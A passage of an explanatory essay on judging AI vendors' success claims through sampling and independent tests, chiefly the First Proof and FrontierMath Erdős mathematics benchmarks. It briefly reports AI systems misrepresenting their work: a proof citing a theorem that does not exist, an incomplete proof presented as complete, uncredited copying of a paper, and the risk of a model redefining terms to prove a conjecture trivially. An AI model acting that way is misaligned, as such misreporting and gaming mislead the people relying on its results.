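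Funders can also set conditions. The US Institute of Education Sciences, which funds research on schools, recommends that applicants explain how they will compare their sample with the target population and adjust for differences, according to a presentation by Northwestern University's STEPP Center. A government that funded AI pilots could ask vendors to do the same.

Governments can require firms to provide information as well as buy it. The voluntary survey on AI had a response rate of about 10%, but the Census Bureau also runs an Annual Business Survey that firms must answer by law. According to PolicyRisk's *Census Invites Gripes on Yearly Business Data Drag*, the 2025 survey went to about 230,000 businesses and non-profits and took an average of 29 minutes to complete. Adding a few questions about which AI products a firm had tried and abandoned would reach customers that vendors' lists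 omit. Regulators have also required complete reporting of drug trials and of crashes involving automated cars, though safety gave them a stronger reason to do so than they would have for a customer-service agent.

Legal duties to disclose deployments need enforcement. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an AI use from the public inventory merely to avoid embarrassment, and a fair list needs that rule. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risks. Most entries also omitted the system's developer, so an auditor could not reliably identify every deployment by one vendor.

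The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could help fill these gaps. It has already worked with the inventories. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO, 2025) reviewed 11 agencies, whose listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO could draw a random sample of inventory entries and check whether each system delivered the benefits the agency expected.

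If a vendor refuses all access, researchers can ask its users for their records. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used chat histories donated by 300 people, who were recruited through a website for paid research. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That requirement suits a study of how regular users' habits change, but it excludes people who tried ChatGPT a few times and gave up. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to recruit those people too, and find a way to include users who don't sign up for paid studies.

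## Independent tests and replications

A random sample of customers shows how well a system has worked for people who bought it, but collecting one takes months and requires the vendor's records. Outsiders can often learn something sooner by running the system themselves. In an independent replication, people who do not answer to the vendor repeat a test or run a new one, under rules they set beforehand.

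### What a repeat can test

Suppose one of the eight success stories is that the support agent cleared a shop's backlog of 500 requests in a weekend. A tester could rerun the agent on the same backlog, see whether other companies can clear their backlogs with it, or write 500 new requests of the same kind and run it on those.

| What the tester repeats | Claim it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
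| The same task, with the same model and harness | The result was as described, and the agent can do it again | Whether the task was unusually easy |
| The same kind of deployment, with other users or at other sites | The result did not depend on that shop's staff, records or help from the vendor | How the agent does on other kinds of request |
| New tasks of the same kind | The agent's success rate over a stated set of tasks | Whether the original story was true |

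*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to repeat an AI result in mathematics: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and independently reconstructing the argument. Rebuilding confirms that the proof is valid, but only a rerun can show whether the model would find it again.

An agent will usually repeat only some of its showcased successes, even if the vendor reported them honestly. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance at each of 80 hard ones. On average, it will succeed at 26, of which 18 are easy and 8 are hard. The vendor publishes those 26. If a tester reruns them, the agent will succeed at about 17 (65%), because some of the original successes were lucky. On 100 new tasks with the same mix, it will succeed at about 26.

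In general, let p be the chance of success at a task and E the average across tasks. The chance that a picked success will succeed again is:

E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The variance, Var(p), measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all equally hard, chance alone determined which ones succeeded, and the rerun rate falls to the agent's average success rate. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, every success will repeat. Most showcases probably lie in between. A rerun rate of 65% does not show that the vendor lied, but a buyer will see a lower success rate on new work.

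### First Proof's first batch

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published, so a model can't have read the answers. The organisers also know that a fairly short proof exists.

For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. They took no funding, and none of them worked for an AI company during the project. When they gave the best public models one attempt each, the models struggled with many of the questions. Anyone could then try the questions. The organisers asked participants for complete transcripts but didn't police human help or grade the answers.

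OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first thought a sixth was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary. The model was still in training, and solved more of the problems as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

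OpenAI acknowledged that this was a sprint and not a controlled evaluation. Its account shows that new problems alone do not make a test fair, because the result is still a showcase if the vendor runs the model, decides how often to try and chooses which attempt to submit. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers also found some of the answers they received nearly impossible to check, and in some cases could not tell how much the AI had done alone.

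### The second batch, and what "seven of ten" counted

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test in *First Proof Second Batch* themselves, between 28 May and 1 June. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them. Each system had one attempt at ten new problems, with 24 hours to finish and no further human input. Entrants had to let First Proof publish their code, logs and answers.

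The problems had proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the service kept no data, and each wrote down beforehand how novel and hard their problem was. For one problem about tropical geometry, the contributors guessed that a good AI system had a 40% to 50% chance of completing the hardest step, but none of the four systems completed it.

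Thirty expert referees then graded 39 solutions, two or three to a solution. The organisers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee would trust another expert to fix it without checking the result. A correct solution could not fail for bad writing or missing citations.

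| System | Problems passed | Which ones | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot, an academic harness | 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a prompt from OpenAI | 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus, an academic harness | 1 | 7 | $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | 7 | All but 4, 8 and 10 | $9,116 |

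The headline result was that AI had passed seven of the ten problems. Tao, one of the leaders of the UCLA team, accurately described these as seven problems on which at least one system received a passing grade. But that total combines the results of four systems, and the referees gave no single system seven passes. To get seven correct proofs, a mathematician would have had to run several systems and then pick out the right answers. For Problem 5, that meant recognising the one correct proof among four submissions, when one of the other three was wrongly presented as complete.

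Adding another system, even a weak one, can enlarge the union of solved problems. If the four systems had succeeded independently at the rates in the table, the union would have contained about nine problems on average. It contained seven because the systems tended to solve the same ones, which is unsurprising since three of the four relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro.

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers lasted longer than its harness allowed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed that problem, but its answer came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil might otherwise have scored seven by itself, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system "six or seven". A rule about failed connections, set in advance, would have avoided this uncertainty.

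Expert referees caught faults that a casual reader would have missed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported proof of Problem 4 quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem. Solutions to Problem 2 passed even though they closely followed another mathematician's paper without proper credit, and one matched it line by line, including its labels. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism.

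### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems between 2 and 5 October, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly.

The entrants in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an updated ProofCouncil, Anthropic's harness Siege, another outside harness called MerLean, and Humanize. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download.

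First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and Humanize none. Every problem was solved by at least one system this time. That is a striking result about what AI can do, but it would badly mislead someone about to use Humanize.

First Proof reports that all ten problems cost $36 with GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 with ProofCouncil, which uses Astra among other models. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, at about 50 times the cost. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. Correct proofs still had other faults. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

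First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This is true of ProofCouncil only if it gets credit for the missing Problem 6. Either way, the comparison is rough, because the problems were different and there were only ten of them. By the method used earlier for a sample of customers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89% for a score of 7 out of 10, and from 24% to 76% for 5 out of 10. These ranges overlap so much that the batches alone cannot show how fast the models improved.

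### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof's problems all had known solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI wanted a success rate for solving unsolved problems, the kind of result that companies had been announcing.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) find five defects in announced results. Tao had already pointed out four: unreported failures, undisclosed attempts and costs, unclear human help, and unclear overlap with earlier literature. The fifth is that nobody runs different models on the same problems, so readers can't tell which model is best or when AI first became able to solve them.

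Their test fixes the rules for every model, which addresses the concerns about failures, costs, human help and comparisons. It also uses open problems, which have no complete published solution to copy, and this removes most of the worry that answers come from the literature. A model may still solve one by combining published ideas, as mathematicians often do.

In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, and included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet connection, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

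The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program checked the proof in a sealed environment that the model could not reach. It also checked that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given. Otherwise, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. At $300 an attempt, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution would cost roughly $10,000, including failed attempts, and they consider that modest for an important open problem.

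The testers also struck GPT-6 Astra's most famous result from the score because it had exceeded the budget. The result was a disproof of Problem 1 on Bloom's site, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the testers had metered its spending at another model's prices. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, which brought the cost of the disproof to $405.

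The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no other set's largest number could be smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be smaller by any factor if the set is large enough. This result counted as a failure under the test's rules, although a marketing department would have made it the lead example.

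### Extra attempts with the same model

Adamczewski and Bloom also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported them separately. Across all its attempts, the model solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. For 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures, the model made two to five complete attempts each, and all 172 failed.

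| Problem | Solved within the $300 limit in the main test | Solved across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | No, it cost $405 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | No | 1 of 3 |

Together, the main test and the extra attempts provide both a controlled success rate and a showcase for the same model. A company could truthfully announce that its AI had settled five open Erdős problems, including his earliest, and leave out the $220,000 cost and the 63 problems it failed to settle. Adamczewski and Bloom warn readers not to treat the five as a benchmark score.

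Their figures also show that the success rate falls when a picked success is repeated. Excluding the one success per problem that a showcase would have reported, the five problems had 9 successes in 15 further attempts, or 60%. The two problems from the main test account for 8 of those 9, and only 1 of the 7 further attempts on the other three succeeded. The 60% is only a rough figure, because the budgets varied and the testers chose how often to retry as they went along, but it is well below 100% and far above 3%, as the formula predicts.

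With only one attempt at each problem, the main test's score of two against none could easily have been luck, but GPT-6 Astra solved both problems again in every repeat. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of Problem 74 and three among its four proofs of Problem 126. Someone who reran the model to confirm a published proof might therefore get a different correct proof.

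### Whether outsiders get the best out of a model

Vendors can object, with some justification, that a poor result in an outsider's test reflects the outsider's skill with the model. Buntz reported, for example, that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. Technical faults can also look like a lack of ability. Princeton's Momus had corrupted runs in First Proof's second batch, and its team regretted the result. FrontierMath Erdős probably understates mathematical ability too, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument needs.

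Outsiders sometimes get more out of a model than its maker does. In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil beat both GPT-6 Astra run with a prompt and Anthropic's own harness on Anthropic's model. Spending more does not guarantee a better result. In the second batch, the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems.

The best approach is for the vendor to prepare the system and someone else to run it. OpenAI wrote the prompt for its entry in the second batch, and Anthropic supplied Siege for the third, so neither could blame the organisers for a clumsy set-up. A tester can report the result from the vendor's set-up, which is closer to what the model can do, alongside one from a standard harness, which is closer to what a buyer without special help will get.

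Independent tests would lose much of their value if developers graded their own runs. Several members of the UCLA team later built a new harness, Ansatz, and tried it on twenty First Proof problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that it solved nine of ten problems in each of two batches, or all ten in one batch if a partial result is counted. An AI verifier gave those verdicts, some of them after continued searches, and the team warns that they differ from expert validation. Ansatz may well be much better than the harness that passed five problems in June, but these scores can't show by how much.

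### Models that outsiders can't use

Some of the most impressive results of 2026 came from unreleased models, including the one behind OpenAI's October mathematics papers. First Proof excludes such models because its purpose is to inform people about systems they can use. A critic could fairly say that its scores therefore lag behind the leading companies' best models.

Outsiders can test a model before its release if the vendor lets them, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with GPT-6 Astra. A company that will not give outsiders access to a model can still give them its results. OpenAI sent a committee of five experts, led by the physicist David Gross, its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a long-standing problem in mathematical physics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can determine whether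 the formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced.

OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. The existence claim passed a careful check, but the check can't show how many other problems the model tried, because the committee saw only what OpenAI sent.

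### Hard problems are a selection too

Bloom picked the 68 conjectures by hand and calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Seven concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his. First Proof's organisers also discarded candidate problems that looked too easy to answer from the literature. Neither list is a random sample of mathematics, so a vendor could complain that outsiders have cherry-picked failures.

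Bloom chose the conjectures before he knew which ones the models would solve, so 3% is a fair success rate for his list, even though the list reflects his taste. It is a poor estimate of the rate on other lists. He had criticised earlier attempts to use his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary hugely in difficulty and many of those that AI solved were obscure and forgotten by mathematicians.

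Random sampling keeps researchers' taste from influencing which problems are tested. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from mathematics preprints posted since February 2026. After filtering out those that were not really open, they had 1,924. They drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

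GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. A stronger version then tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest with access to the earlier attempts. The median cost per attempt was under $2 at every stage. Together the models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering 62.5% of the conjectures. A second copy of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, covering about 105 of the 200 conjectures.

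No experts checked those answers, and some of the counterexamples only exploit careless wording. One answer to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, the simplest group there is, which the conjecture was almost certainly meant to exclude. Roughly 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two stages were objects on a specialist's standard list of things to try.

| Test | Problems | Result |
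|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 of the most interesting open Erdős problems | 3% for the best model, checked by computer |
| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | 200 random conjectures from recent preprints | About 52% for three models in turn, checked by a model |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 solved but unpublished problems | 90% for the best system, checked by experts |

All three tests took place within a few months of each other and used some version of GPT-6 Astra. Most of the gap between 3% and 90% comes from the choice of problems, though the different budgets and checks also contribute. The type of answer also varies with the list of problems. Counterexamples made up 56% of the solutions that Jenne and colleagues collected, but only 21% of OpenAI's October results, according to Leech and colleagues. A conjecture from a recent preprint is much more likely to be false for some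 simple, unnoticed reason than a conjecture that mathematicians have worked on for decades.

### Results that age within months

These scores will soon be a poor guide to the best available system, because a better model may be on sale by the time an outsider publishes a test. OpenAI's entry in First Proof went from $117 and five problems in June to $36 and seven in October.

The tests themselves can be quick. First Proof published its second batch 13 days after testing began and its third after 12 days. Finding the problems took much longer, about three months for the second batch, but organisers can do that before a model comes out. They can then test the model in the week of its release, or earlier if the vendor agrees.

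A benchmark can also test each new model on the same problems. This measures progress more cleanly than new problems do, but published solutions may end up in later models' training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping every conjecture solved before the newest model's training data ended, and comparing all models on the rest. First Proof writes new problems for each batch, with the next due in January 2027. That keeps the answers secret, but makes it harder to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier batch.

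Showcases go out of date as quickly as tests do, and the websites that display them usually don't give a date. An old test at least has a method that someone can run again.

### A protocol for a third party

Independent tests from 2026 already include most of what a good protocol needs. FrontierMath Erdős used a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, and gave each model up to 72 hours per problem. First Proof added blind grading by experts. Kapoor and colleagues recorded every human intervention as an agent spent days publishing an iPhone app, though they did only one full run. None of these tests compared ordinary users with experts or measured how much difference a vendor's help makes. Experiments with medical chatbots and office software show that such differences can be large.

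To test the support agent, a consumer group or trade body could write 200 customer requests for a mock company, along with the company's records and an agreed standard for a correct answer, and keep them secret until the test begins. It would recruit 40 teams to install the agent, 20 with experience of such systems and 20 without. Half of each group, chosen by lottery, would have an engineer from the vendor for two days. Every team would have the same two days and $500 to spend on the model.

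Suppose the average share of requests resolved correctly is:

| | No help from the vendor | Help from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams | 40% | 60% |
| Expert teams | 65% | 75% |

A typical showcase has an expert team and a vendor's engineer on site. A typical buyer has an ordinary team and no engineer, and should expect 40%, or 60% if the vendor will sell the same help. The engineer adds 20 percentage points for ordinary teams and 10 for experts, so the vendor's help can partly make up for a buyer's lack of skill.

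If the ten teams in each cell differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two cells has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The 20-point gain for ordinary teams is then clearly real, but the 10-point gain for experts could be chance. Adding more requests would barely narrow the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between teams.

The graders should not know which team an answer came from. If the tester also mixes in answers from human support staff, the graders can compare the agent with the alternative without knowing which is which. The scoring should discourage bluffing, as First Proof's now does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, passing the request to a person earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. An agent that is right with probability p gains by answering only if:

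p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The tester should set this ratio before the test and tell the vendor, since a good agent will adjust to it.

The tester should also decide in advance how many retries a team gets after a server failure, and should measure spending at the prices customers pay. It should then publish the requests, prompts, logs, costs and grades for all 40 teams, including any that gave up before their agent answered a customer.
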